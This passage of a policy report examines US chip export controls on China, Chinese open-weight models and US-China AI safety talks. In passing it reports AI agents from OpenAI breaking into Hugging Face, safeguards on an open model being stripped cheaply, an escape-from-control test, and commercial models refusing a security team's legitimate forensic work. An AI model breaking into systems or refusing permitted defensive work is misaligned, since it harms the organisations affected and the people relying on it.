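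None of these companies has left the frontier yet, and others have been joining. The Information's *China's AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* reports that three big companies from other parts of Chinese tech, which it compares to Epic Games, Apple and DoorDash, have begun building large models from scratch despite three years of controls. The November 2026 rule on rented chips is a harder test, because those chips were China's largest source of compute.

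Controls could also concentrate scarce chips in a few Chinese companies. Zhou argues that the economics of training are getting worse for developers without their own cloud business or custom chips, which favours giants such as Alibaba. The state could also pool the chips itself, as CSIS predicts. This would leave fewer developers but could bring the strongest one closer to the American frontier. If three equal labs combined their chips, they would have three times the compute of each lab alone. That equals about nine months of growth at the rate McGuire reports for frontier training runs, which is more than the average Chinese lag. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the risk depends on the gap between the top two teams as well as the number of teams, so a merger like this might make the race more dangerous.

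Limiting chip sales to other countries is the remaining way to keep the number of frontier developers small. The withdrawn Diffusion Rule would have let 18 close allies buy nearly as many chips as they liked and kept out China, Russia and other embargoed countries. Most other countries would have faced a cap of roughly 50,000 H100-equivalents each through 2027, with exceptions for small orders and approved companies. Fifty thousand would have been too few to keep a developer at the frontier. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of the chips it makes with Google in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

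The rule would probably have excluded few real contenders, because the cost of training keeps most countries out with or without a cap. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 per cent of the AI compute installed since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 per cent is in China, leaving less than a fifth for the rest of the world.

### How controls can add developers

American controls give Chinese companies a reason to buy Chinese chips, whose supply no foreign government can cut off directly. In 2024, almost every notable Chinese model used American hardware. *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* (Shen 2026) lists five models that had been trained on Chinese chips by June 2026, and reports that more labs were trying to move the early stages of training onto those chips.

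A domestic supply of chips lets a Chinese developer stay at the frontier when the United States might otherwise have priced it out, though it doesn't create a new developer by itself. It also means that Washington can no longer offer chips in return for good behaviour. For now the supply is small. A Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI. Export controls on memory should keep Huawei far behind Nvidia for at least the next two years. So Chinese chips can probably support a few developers, but not a large number working at the American pace.

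Other governments may also build their own capacity because they no longer trust American supply. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how, in June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get licences before giving any foreigner access to its two most advanced models. Anthropic couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone, and businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning. The order covered models, not chips, but a government that depends on American chips could reasonably conclude that it can't rely on that supply either.

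Such a government has limited options. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the cost of staying at the frontier at least doubles every year and may more than triple. They think small and middle powers can control how they run models and what data they use, but cannot train frontier models at the leaders' pace. They recommend negotiated guarantees of access, open-weight models as a fallback, and pooled regional projects. A pooled project is the most plausible way for a third government to reach the frontier, but none is close to doing so.

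### Who is at the frontier now

The number of developers depends on how strict the definition is.

| Test | United States | China | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has led the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, since 2023 | Every leader | None | None |
| Among the five developers with the most compute | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Builds very large models that compete with the best | At least 5 | About 6 | 0 |

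Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI as the five developers with the most compute. It also counts the leading Chinese labs as frontier developers because their models are competitive. The six Chinese labs are DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance, Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu, also known as Z.ai. Chang's *Zhipu, DeepSeek push China's trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown* (2026) reported that Chinese developers were pushing further into very large models despite the restrictions.

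Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported in November that the gap could reach nine months. Few notable models come from other countries. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China and 5 from South Korea. The index's web page, *Research and Development*, gives 59 for the United States and 35 for China. These are counts of models, not developers, and a notable model can be well short of the frontier.

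If the controls made all four Chinese companies without a big cloud business give up, leaving Alibaba and ByteDance, the number of developers would fall from about eleven to seven. Armstrong and colleagues' formula would then give a risk of 88 per cent instead of 92, on the same assumptions as before. Nothing changes in Gan's model, because labs race at full speed once there are four of them. Both models show a large improvement only when the number falls to two or three, but five of the eleven are American companies that the controls don't restrict.

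The effect on agreements is also small for now, since every developer on the list is subject to the US or Chinese government. It would become large if controls pushed a third government to build a frontier lab, or if cheaper training let one do so. The strongest case for limiting chip sales to third countries is therefore that it could help keep the number of governments with frontier developers at two, though those countries have an obvious reason to object.

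### A non-proliferation treaty for chips

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes replacing one country's controls with a shared rule. The rule is modeled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which bars its members from exporting nuclear material to countries that don't meet the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Under Belfield's "Secure Chips Agreement", a new international AI agency would set safety standards for frontier training, and members would not sell large quantities of the most advanced chips to any country until the agency found it compliant.

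Belfield argues that this would be easier to run than the nuclear version. Each sensitive good in the nuclear trade has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. Only the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would need to take an active part. Stockpiling wouldn't help a country much, because chips go out of date within a few years. Members would also have a selfish reason to enforce the rule, since an unregulated "compute haven" could undercut their own companies, as a tax haven does.

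The agreement would make every new developer accept the same rules, but it would not cap the number of developers. By Gan's numbers, the shared rules matter more than how many developers there are.

The main objection to a chip agreement is that it would be unfair. Critics of the NPT say it divides the world into countries that are allowed to have a dangerous technology and countries that are not, and Belfield accepts that a chip agreement would invite the same complaint. The countries with the chips would write the rules. Large buyers with little AI regulation, such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, might resent losing access. Under the NPT, the nuclear powers promised to work towards giving up their own weapons, but Belfield's plan includes no comparable commitment from the leading AI countries.

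They would have to regulate their own developers, however, and the agency would also have a duty to spread the benefits of AI. Belfield adds that the fair comparison is with the existing controls, which offer China no way to earn access. But Belfield thinks China would probably not join the agency even if it could, because of its rivalry with the United States, its objections to the controls and Western fears of espionage. The agreement would then bind countries that have no frontier developers but not China, the one rival that has six.

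Belfield acknowledges that the plan would encourage China to make its own chips, but wrote in 2024 that self-sufficiency was "years if not decades away". Huawei's output suggests that this is still true of quantity. The June 2026 order is a newer problem for the plan. Allies that had broken no rule lost access to American models overnight, and a country will accept inspections in return for chips only if it expects the chips to keep coming.

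## Whether chip scarcity pushes Chinese labs toward efficient open-weight models

Critics of chip controls often argue that the shortage of chips has pushed Chinese labs to use each chip more efficiently and to release open-weight models. If so, the controls help spread capable AI that no government can recall. But a shortage could make a lab more efficient without making it more open, and there is better evidence that the shortage has made Chinese labs efficient than that it has led them to publish their models.

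### Ways to do more with fewer chips

Developers can save computing power by building a sparse model, which uses only some of its parameters at a time. DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion for each word or part of a word, so it does roughly an eighteenth of the arithmetic of a conventional model that size. Developers can also use less precise numbers. Eight-bit numbers take up half the memory of 16-bit ones, and a chip can usually multiply about twice as many per second, though rounding errors can spoil the training if engineers aren't careful. A model also keeps a record of the conversation in the chip's fast memory while it writes an answer, and compressing that record lets the chip serve more people at once.

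At least one of the methods DeepSeek used to train V3 was a direct response to the controls. It trained the model on Nvidia's H800, whose links to other chips Nvidia had slowed to comply with the 2022 rules. DeepSeek's engineers set aside part of each chip to manage the traffic over those links, which would have been much less worthwhile on an unrestricted chip. Chatham House attributes DeepSeek's low costs to better memory management and to synthetic data (training data that AI models generate).

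### Why a lab short of chips might publish its model

A lab that keeps its model private has to run it for every customer. If the lab publishes the weights, other companies can run the model, including American cloud companies that can buy as many Nvidia chips as they can afford. The lab gives up some fees but gains users it couldn't have served.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 fits this pattern. Moonshot opened the model to users on its own service on 16 July 2026 and published the weights eleven days later, according to the timeline in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026). In between, the company said that demand was pushing its GPUs to the limit (*The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI*, 2026). K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips to run it, so publishing the weights mostly helped cloud companies and other large organisations. The timing doesn't prove that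 the shortage led Moonshot to publish the weights, because it may have already planned to.

Releasing a model's weights also helps a lab attract developers and build its reputation. People who build products on a free model may keep using the lab's later models, and foreign customers who don't want to send their data to a Chinese company can run the model on their own machines.

### What developers did after each American rule

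Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, searched public records for signs of a shift towards efficiency and openness. They counted forks on GitHub, the main website for sharing code, in the five weeks around each of four events: the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022, which subsidises American chip factories, and the export rules of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024. A fork is a copy of a project that a programmer makes to use or change.

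The researchers compared language-model projects with other software, and activity in China with activity in the United States. The comparison with other software removes the effect of anything that affected all programmers in a country, such as a holiday. Around the four events, weekly forks of language-model projects rose by an average of 0.143 per project in China and 0.012 in the United States. The difference was largest around the rules that directly restricted advanced chips.

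They also counted research papers on saving compute, such as work on compressing models or running them on phones. China's output of these papers grew relative to America's after October 2022.

Jin and colleagues describe these results as associations, and there are several reasons not to read them as proof of cause:

- The researchers didn't know where each programmer was, so they guessed from the time of day. They counted forks in the first 18 hours of the day as Chinese and the remaining six as American. If the clock was Coordinated Universal Time, which GitHub's public records use, the "Chinese" hours included Europe's working day and the American morning. A worldwide rise spread evenly over the day would look three times as large in China. The measured rise was twelve times as large, so this probably doesn't explain all of it, but it makes the size of the effect unreliable.
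- DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December 2024, within five weeks of the last event. A popular new Chinese model would have led to more copying in China whatever Washington had done.
- The paper counts are totals, not shares. Chinese AI research grew sharply over the same years, so the number of Chinese papers on efficiency could have risen even if their share of all Chinese AI papers had stayed the same.

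The fork counts are also a poor test of the claim about openness, because they show which projects programmers copied, not which models companies chose to publish. A better test would compare labs with plenty of chips to labs with few and see which published more models.

Jin and colleagues compared 189 official open-weight models with 1,792 versions that other people had adapted from them. Among small, medium and large models, the best adapted versions repeatedly matched or beat the official ones. This is one reason why publishing might appeal to a lab with few chips, since the lab can benefit from improvements that other people make with their own chips.

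### Efficiency has other causes too

American labs have far more chips than Chinese labs but still work hard on efficiency, because every query costs them money. Google researchers were building sparse models with more than a trillion parameters in 2021, before the controls began. OpenAI released two open-weight models in 2025, and the larger one runs on a single GPU. Jin and colleagues cite Stanford's AI Index, which found that the cost of running a system as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Competition also puts pressure on prices. *China’s AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices* (Liu, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI would cut the price of one of its models by 80 per cent.

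Low prices can also make Chinese models look more efficient than they are. Commey cites estimates from Britain's AI Security Institute that a long simulated hacking exercise would cost, at advertised prices, about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. But prices also depend on how much profit or loss the seller accepts. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party jointly investigated Chinese models and found that leading Chinese developers were making heavy losses, supported by state funds and subsidised compute.

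Low training costs can also be a sign of copying. The two committees concluded that much of China's apparent progress comes from abilities extracted from American models. Mahmood (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, told Congress that China's weakness in chips, money and talent pushes it to compete by illegitimate means. If that's right, the chip shortage has led to distillation at least as much as to invention.

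Two measures may soon allow a better test of this. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic introduced new defences against distillation in October 2026, including limits on users' ability to edit conversation history. The remote-access rule followed in November. If Chinese models keep improving cheaply while both measures hold, that will be good evidence that their efficiency comes from the labs' own work.

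Even real efficiency gains don't make up for a lack of chips. Finding better algorithms takes compute, and Anthropic adds that better algorithms multiply the value of compute rather than replace it. Openness also tends to erase the advantage that efficiency brings. If a Chinese lab with a tenth of an American lab's chips finds a method that doubles what each chip can do, it can do a fifth of the American lab's work. But if it publishes the method, the American lab can adopt it and the gap returns to ten to one.

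Chinese executives' complaints about the shortage are also hard to reconcile with the idea that scarcity has helped them overall, even though executives who want more chips have a reason to stress the shortage and Anthropic has a reason to repeat what they say. The cloud executive whom Anthropic quotes also dismissed the worry that imports would slow China's efforts to make its own chips.

Brundage and Werner (2025) wrote in *America First Meets Safety First* that the controls had unintentionally pushed Chinese researchers to use chips more efficiently, but on balance had still slowed the rate at which China was catching up. This remains the most plausible reading.

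### Openness as a business and state strategy

Companies with plenty of chips have published their models too. Meta released Llama and acknowledged that wide adoption of its models also benefits Meta. Alibaba released over 100 versions of Qwen 2.5 in 2024, as Jin and colleagues note. Its large cloud business can earn money by renting computers to people who run those models. Open models also sell well abroad. Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Models Gain Ground Overseas as Open Source Challenges US Rivals* (2026) reported an investor's view that they could draw market share and future revenue away from closed American rivals.

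The Chinese government promoted open technology well before the first chip controls. Jin and colleagues trace the policy to the "Internet Plus" strategy of 2015 and the five-year plan that began in 2021, which encouraged open-source communities and sharing software and data. The controls may have made the policy more attractive, since a country that relies on open models is harder to cut off. The State Council, China's cabinet, has since called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". The House committees quote researchers at a state academy who described cheap exports as a way to create lasting dependence on Chinese technology.

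If chip shortages were the main reason labs publish their models, they should publish more as the controls tighten. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Anthropic wrote in May that Chinese labs seemed to be keeping their best models private, though it gave no examples. The House committees reported that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing had considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. But Moonshot published K3 in July, and Zhipu had released a highly capable open-weight model by September. Labs may simply restrict access to their models more as those models become good enough to charge for.

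The export controls probably made Chinese labs somewhat more efficient. They may also have encouraged openness, but many of the same models would quite likely have come out without the controls.

### When nobody can take a model back

Whatever the cause, open release changes the risks, because a developer can't switch off a copy on someone else's computer or block the person misusing it. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control on publication, so export controls have to act at other points. Chip controls can slow the training of the next model but can't stop a lab from publishing one it has already trained.

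The House committees estimate that anyone can strip the safeguards from Zhipu's newest open-weight model for a few thousand dollars of compute. In September 2026 an American developer reported that this model could build complete cyberattacks on its own about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release five months earlier. The committees also cite reports that the attacker who breached several of South Korea's largest financial institutions that autumn used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Because of such risks, CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that governments should consider what Chinese systems can do, not only how far behind they are.

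Open weights also help safety researchers, who can examine the parameters directly, retrain a model to find abilities it doesn't normally show, and publish the results without the developer's permission. Being able to run DeepSeek's models themselves helped outsiders test their resistance to jailbreaks so thoroughly.

Open-weight models can also help defenders. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, Hugging Face's security team tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions with commercial frontier models. Those models refused because the material contained real attack code. The team finished the work with GLM-5.2 on its own computers, which also kept the evidence in-house.

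### Whom withholding a model delays

Commey's paper offers a way to weigh these benefits against the dangers. It divides the people affected into sophisticated attackers such as state agencies, opportunistic attackers who use whatever is easy to get, and defenders. If a lab withholds a model, sophisticated attackers and defenders look for a substitute. They might build, steal or distil one, or download a rival lab's.

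Each group finds a substitute at a constant rate, λ, so its chance of still being without one after *t* years is e^(−λ*t*). If the model is equally useful to everyone, this chance also measures how much immediate release would add to the group's abilities at that date.

In the paper's baseline, λ, the rate at which a group finds a substitute for a withheld model, is 0.95 a year for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders. After one year, the attackers have a 39 per cent chance of still lacking a substitute and the defenders a 50 per cent chance, so withholding the model holds back defenders more than sophisticated attackers. But opportunistic attackers have almost no way to find a substitute, so release gives them nearly the full benefit of the model. Whether release is wise depends largely on how much damage opportunistic attackers would do.

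Commey also compared four policies, using illustrative values for harms and benefits. Giving the model to selected defenders for 1.72 years and then publishing it with safeguards did best. Immediate release with safeguards was a close second, followed by permanent control and then release with minimal restrictions. The 1.72-year figure is not very informative because it is near the two-year maximum that Commey allowed. Across 2,048 other combinations of values, immediate release with safeguards was best in 44 per cent and permanent control in 18 per cent, but these shares changed a lot when Commey changed the range of values. Permanent control did best when misuse was severe and substitutes were slow to arrive.

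Open releases from Chinese labs bring substitutes for American models sooner, which weakens the case for American labs to withhold their models. In cybersecurity, selected defenders had a head start of roughly five months, the time between Mythos Preview and Zhipu's model. Only organisations that fixed their software in that time got the full benefit. Chip controls can lengthen such a head start by delaying the next Chinese model. They would shorten it if they led Chinese labs to publish models they would otherwise have kept private, but there is little evidence that the controls have this effect.

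### Whether the United States should ban Chinese open-weight models

American officials have spent much of 2026 debating whether to keep these models out of the country. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported in June that an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist. The administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing.

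Kimi K3 revived the idea a month later. Officials were considering security warnings, regulatory pressure and limits on government purchases, any of which could discourage American companies from using Chinese models even without a formal ban. *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quoted Chinese experts who said that restrictions would expose American weaknesses and not stop China's progress.

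There was still no ban by mid-October, when Zhou described a mixture of technical defences, purchasing bans and support for American competitors. In September, The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI* (2026) had reported on a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. In November the administration was considering requiring companies to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). Airbnb, for example, runs its customer service agent on Qwen.

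The House committees went further in their report of 20 November. Its 12 recommendations include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). The committees compare the models to telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which American carriers bought because it was cheap. Congress later had to spend $5 billion to replace it. They argue that a model would be harder to remove, because companies can adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without saying where it came from.

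This is a reasonable argument about espionage and dependence, but a ban would do much less about misuse. Criminals and foreign governments would still have the weights, while a law-abiding security team like Hugging Face's would lose a tool that had worked when American services refused to help. The committees' narrower restrictions would avoid much of this harm, though operators of critical infrastructure also have to defend their systems and may need such tools. A ban could also make publishing less attractive to Chinese labs by cutting them off from American developers, but they could still seek users in the rest of the world.

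The committees also want an American open-weight model that defenders could use instead, but attackers could download it too, and nobody could recall it either.

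## How China reads the controls and what that did to safety talks

Critics of the chip controls argue that when Americans warn about the dangers of AI while withholding chips, Chinese leaders conclude that the warnings are a cover for containment, the Cold War term for holding a rival back. They say China then sees no point in cooperating on safety, and the two countries fail to reach the agreement that many safety researchers think they need.

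There is good evidence that Chinese officials and scholars read American safety talk this way. It is much less clear that cooperation fails as a result, because Beijing has repeatedly agreed to discuss AI safety within weeks of a new American restriction.

### The Chinese answer to Amodei

In his September 2026 essay on pacing, Amodei called for safety cooperation, writing that slowing AI down worldwide would require China's help. In the same essay, he wanted Washington to keep chips and chipmaking machines from China. People's Daily's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes his prediction that such measures would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years".

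Two days later a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry about the essay. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI, according to the Associated Press report in ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). An editorial in the state-run Global Times was blunter. It called the essay a "Cold War playbook" and said its true agenda was to curb Chinese AI, as The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026) reported.

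The commerce ministry probably never gave a harsher reply that has been attributed to it. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, wrote that the ministry had called the essay further proof of American "technological hegemony". The phrase seems to come from a statement the ministry made on 9 September, three days before Amodei published. That statement, which appears in Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), answered three American security agencies that had accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. But the ministry also complained of a "computing power monopoly", so it evidently sees the chip rules and the accusations of copying as parts of one policy.

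The Global Times asked three Chinese experts about the essay, and People's Daily republished their answers. Xiang Ligang, a commentator on telecoms and technology, found it contradictory that Amodei wants China to help slow AI down and also wants to restrict its access to chips, compute and models so that it falls further behind. Xiao Qian, vice dean of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, suspected a commercial motive, because Chinese open models compete with Anthropic's on cost and performance, and cutting Chinese companies off from American technology would protect Anthropic's position. Liu Shaoshan, who runs research on robotics and AI at an institute in Shenzhen and used to work with Amodei, said that an AI company gains political importance and a higher valuation when people believe that AI will decide the fate of nations. But Liu also said that people should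 take the long-term risks seriously.

A state newspaper picked these three, so their agreement is weak evidence of what Chinese experts in general think. The newspaper also applied the same reading to the American debate over slowing AI down. In Qi (2026), *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, Chinese experts argued that both sides of that debate are trying to contain China.

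Xiang is right that Amodei wrote that he wants to slow China down. That doesn't make safety a pretext, because Amodei thinks American companies need a lead before they can slow down themselves, so the two requests are parts of one plan. But a Chinese official could accept that Amodei is sincere and still dislike a plan in which China helps with the slowdown and stays behind. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told the Associated Press that the obvious question for Beijing was what cooperation on frontier safety would look like while the United States restricted China's access to frontier compute.

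President Trump made the suspicious reading easier. The day after the essay appeared, he played down calls for the government to slow AI development and said that "whoever wins AI, wins".

### What Chinese officials do about safety

The commerce ministry's angriest statements also contain offers to talk. In July 2026 it described American threats of sanctions over distillation as "AI hegemony", but in the same statement it hoped that the two countries would strengthen their dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to stop threatening sanctions against Chinese AI firms* (2026). In its statement of 9 September, the ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington used distillation as an excuse to act against Chinese AI companies, according to Yin's *商务部：中方反对美方在人工智能领域推行科技霸权、搞算力垄断* (2026). In the same statement it said that China was willing to hold professional discussions on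 an equal footing, and that the two presidents had already agreed to a government dialogue.

Some of China's complaints about the controls are bargaining. Anthropic notes that the people in China who call the controls futile seem to be mainly officials and state media, who probably hope to influence American policy. Officials who warn that the controls will damage cooperation could have the same motive. The two complaints are also hard to reconcile, since it would be strange to call controls that don't work suppression.

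Beijing's distrust of American supply looks more genuine. MacCarthy thinks the authorities would rather use worse chips from Huawei for a time than depend on American ones permanently. *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the American chips Washington had licensed for sale to China were still not moving. If MacCarthy is right about the reason, China has been turning down better chips, which a government that was only posturing would be unlikely to do.

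Thorbecke (2026) notes in *The AI arms race has a new front*, a Bloomberg column, that Chinese officials publicly dismiss existential threats from AI as American fearmongering. Yet the government acts as if the danger were real. Its AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, published in September 2026, lists loss of control among the risks, and officials have announced plans for a law covering the whole life cycle of AI.

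Chinese AI companies have also started to do more on safety. Thorbecke cites an analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and mid-September 2026, only 3.6 per cent of which had published safety reports. Since then Tencent has published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model that includes outside evaluations of frontier risks, the first from a major Chinese AI company. DeepSeek hired an outside party to test whether its V4 Pro system could escape human control, and Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of its latest model before releasing it.

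Chinese policymakers have written loss of control into their own rules, which suggests they don't see it as purely an American invention. Thorbecke attributes this to the Communist Party's obsession with control and says it has little reason to tolerate machines that might threaten its grip. That motive would exist whatever Washington did about chips, which is a reason to doubt that the controls can destroy China's interest in safety, even if they make it less willing to work on safety with Americans.

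Some Chinese scientists sought that joint work while the controls were in place. In March 2024 the computer scientists Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin joined Bengio and other Western researchers in Beijing and signed a statement on lines that AI development should not cross, including systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu, said recently that self-improving AI would require international cooperation to guarantee safety for the whole world. MacCarthy also points to a report on frontier safety that uses much the same vocabulary and threat assessments as Western researchers. It was written by a committee of the World Internet Conference, a body affiliated with China's internet regulator.

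Others would keep chip controls separate from safety talks. The commentator Zhang Yue, in Yicai Global's *Fiercer China-US AI Rivalry Calls for Closer Cooperation* (2026), thinks it unrealistic to expect either country to stop competing over advanced chips. Zhang would accept strict limits on chips and military AI while the two countries cooperate on safety testing and crisis communication. In early November, Zhang judged that the two governments had made more progress on AI that year than expected, although the United States had continued to tighten its controls.

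### Controls and talks in date order

If the controls made China refuse to talk, official contacts should become rare after each new restriction and increase again when Washington relaxes the controls. The table lists the main American decisions alongside the main official contacts.

| Date | American restrictions | Official contacts on AI |
|---|---|---|
| October to November 2023 | Tighter chip rules | China joins the first global AI safety summit, in Britain; Biden and Xi agree to hold talks on AI |
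| May 2024 | No new chip rules | First government talks on AI, in Geneva |
| November to December 2024 | Memory restrictions and 140 additions to the blacklist, 2 December | Biden and Xi agree on human control of nuclear weapons, 16 November |
| April 2025 | H20 restricted, then allowed again | No official AI talks |
| December 2025 | H200 sales allowed | No official AI talks |
| May 2026 | No new chip rules | Trump and Xi agree in Beijing to hold an AI dialogue |
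| September 2026 | Security agencies accuse Chinese companies of distillation | First session of the dialogue; agreement on a channel for AI incidents |
| November 2026 | Remote-access rule takes effect, 19 November | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen the same day |

The Geneva talks of 14 May 2024 are the best example for people who think the controls hinder safety talks. The American delegation raised the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese delegation objected to American "restrictions and suppression" in AI and wanted the United Nations to be the main forum for governing it. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round before Biden left office.

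But the two governments had agreed in November 2023 to hold those talks, four weeks after Washington tightened the chip rules. In November 2024, at a meeting in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. China had not publicly committed to this before, and the controls had been in place for two years.

Sixteen days after Lima, the Commerce Department restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory to China. China retaliated the next day by banning exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, three materials that chipmakers and arms manufacturers need. It retaliated through trade again in October 2025, announcing sweeping controls on rare earths after Washington extended its trade blacklist to the subsidiaries of listed companies. China had no AI dialogue with the United States to break off at the time, so these episodes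 can't show whether it would have ended one in response.

American politics had at least as much to do with the lack of talks in 2025 as China's reaction to the controls did. At the Paris AI summit in February, Vice President JD Vance warned other countries against working with authoritarian governments on AI and said that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. The United States refused to sign the summit's declaration, which China signed.

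Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 restarted official contact, although the two sides signed nothing on AI guardrails, according to Stan. Anthropic published its paper calling for tighter controls on 14 May, in the middle of the visit, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment* (2026). The two presidents still agreed to a government dialogue.

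The first session took place in the United States in September, during a round of trade consultations and less than two weeks after the American security agencies' accusations. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as candid, in-depth and constructive. China's commerce ministry later presented the session as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Diplomats and security officials had led the Geneva talks, but the lead negotiators this time were Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng, who also handle tariffs.

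Xi then made a state visit to Washington. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that the two sides would formally establish the dialogue, hold the next round in November and set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

The talks stopped there, for reasons that, by the American side's account, had nothing to do with chips. Xi publicly called for AI to stay "under human control" while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) quotes Trump as intending to "leave it exactly where it is" on regulating advanced AI, with the Justice Department as the main guardrail. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, reported "no specific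 new AI developments". Xi gives up little by calling for human control, and nobody knows what China would have accepted if Trump had offered more. Still, the United States has little to offer in an agreement to limit every country's AI companies if it won't limit its own.

In October China's commerce ministry objected again, this time to American sanctions on Chinese AI companies (Beijing Review, *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies*, 2026). The next round of talks remained scheduled for November. Two days before the Shenzhen summit, Bessent still expected those talks to cover the safety of advanced AI and wanted each side to be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents. But neither government had said publicly who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but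 Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

The summit took place on 19 November, the day the remote-access rule began. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, described hand-holding, a brief hug and an hour of talks, and reported that Xi stressed the need to manage differences. The Chinese government's summary had one line on AI, which called for better communication and for keeping AI "always under human control". Trump said he and Xi had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. Bessent added that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions, which Thorbecke called "the lowest imaginable bar for cooperation".

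The two presidents also have not settled on a definition of the technology they are discussing. In September the White House said that they had agreed to call it "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). They discussed superintelligence in Shenzhen without defining it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

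This record counts against the claim that controls make China refuse to talk. The contacts of November 2023, September 2026 and November 2026 all came within a month of a new restriction or accusation. Controls may still keep the talks shallow, since nothing China has agreed to so far would slow a Chinese lab or let foreigners inspect one. But the United States, which is not the target of any chip controls, hasn't agreed to anything that would do this to its own labs either.

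### Strength or restraint

Anthropic and its critics agree that the US and China should talk about AI safety but disagree about what would make the talks productive. Anthropic holds that the prospects for productive talks are "best when the US maintains a large capabilities advantage". It argues that a lead gives Americans more influence over AI safety in China and is a precondition for getting favourable terms from an authoritarian government.

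The release of Mythos Preview fits this theory. After Anthropic gave the model to selected partners in April 2026, a Chinese cybersecurity analyst whom the company quotes complained that China was "still sharpening our swords" while the other side had mounted a Gatling gun. Xi agreed to the AI dialogue a month later. But a month is very little time for one model to change Chinese policy, and a model so good at hacking could also have made the danger obvious to both governments. The plan for an incident channel came after OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems in July, which would have worried both governments.

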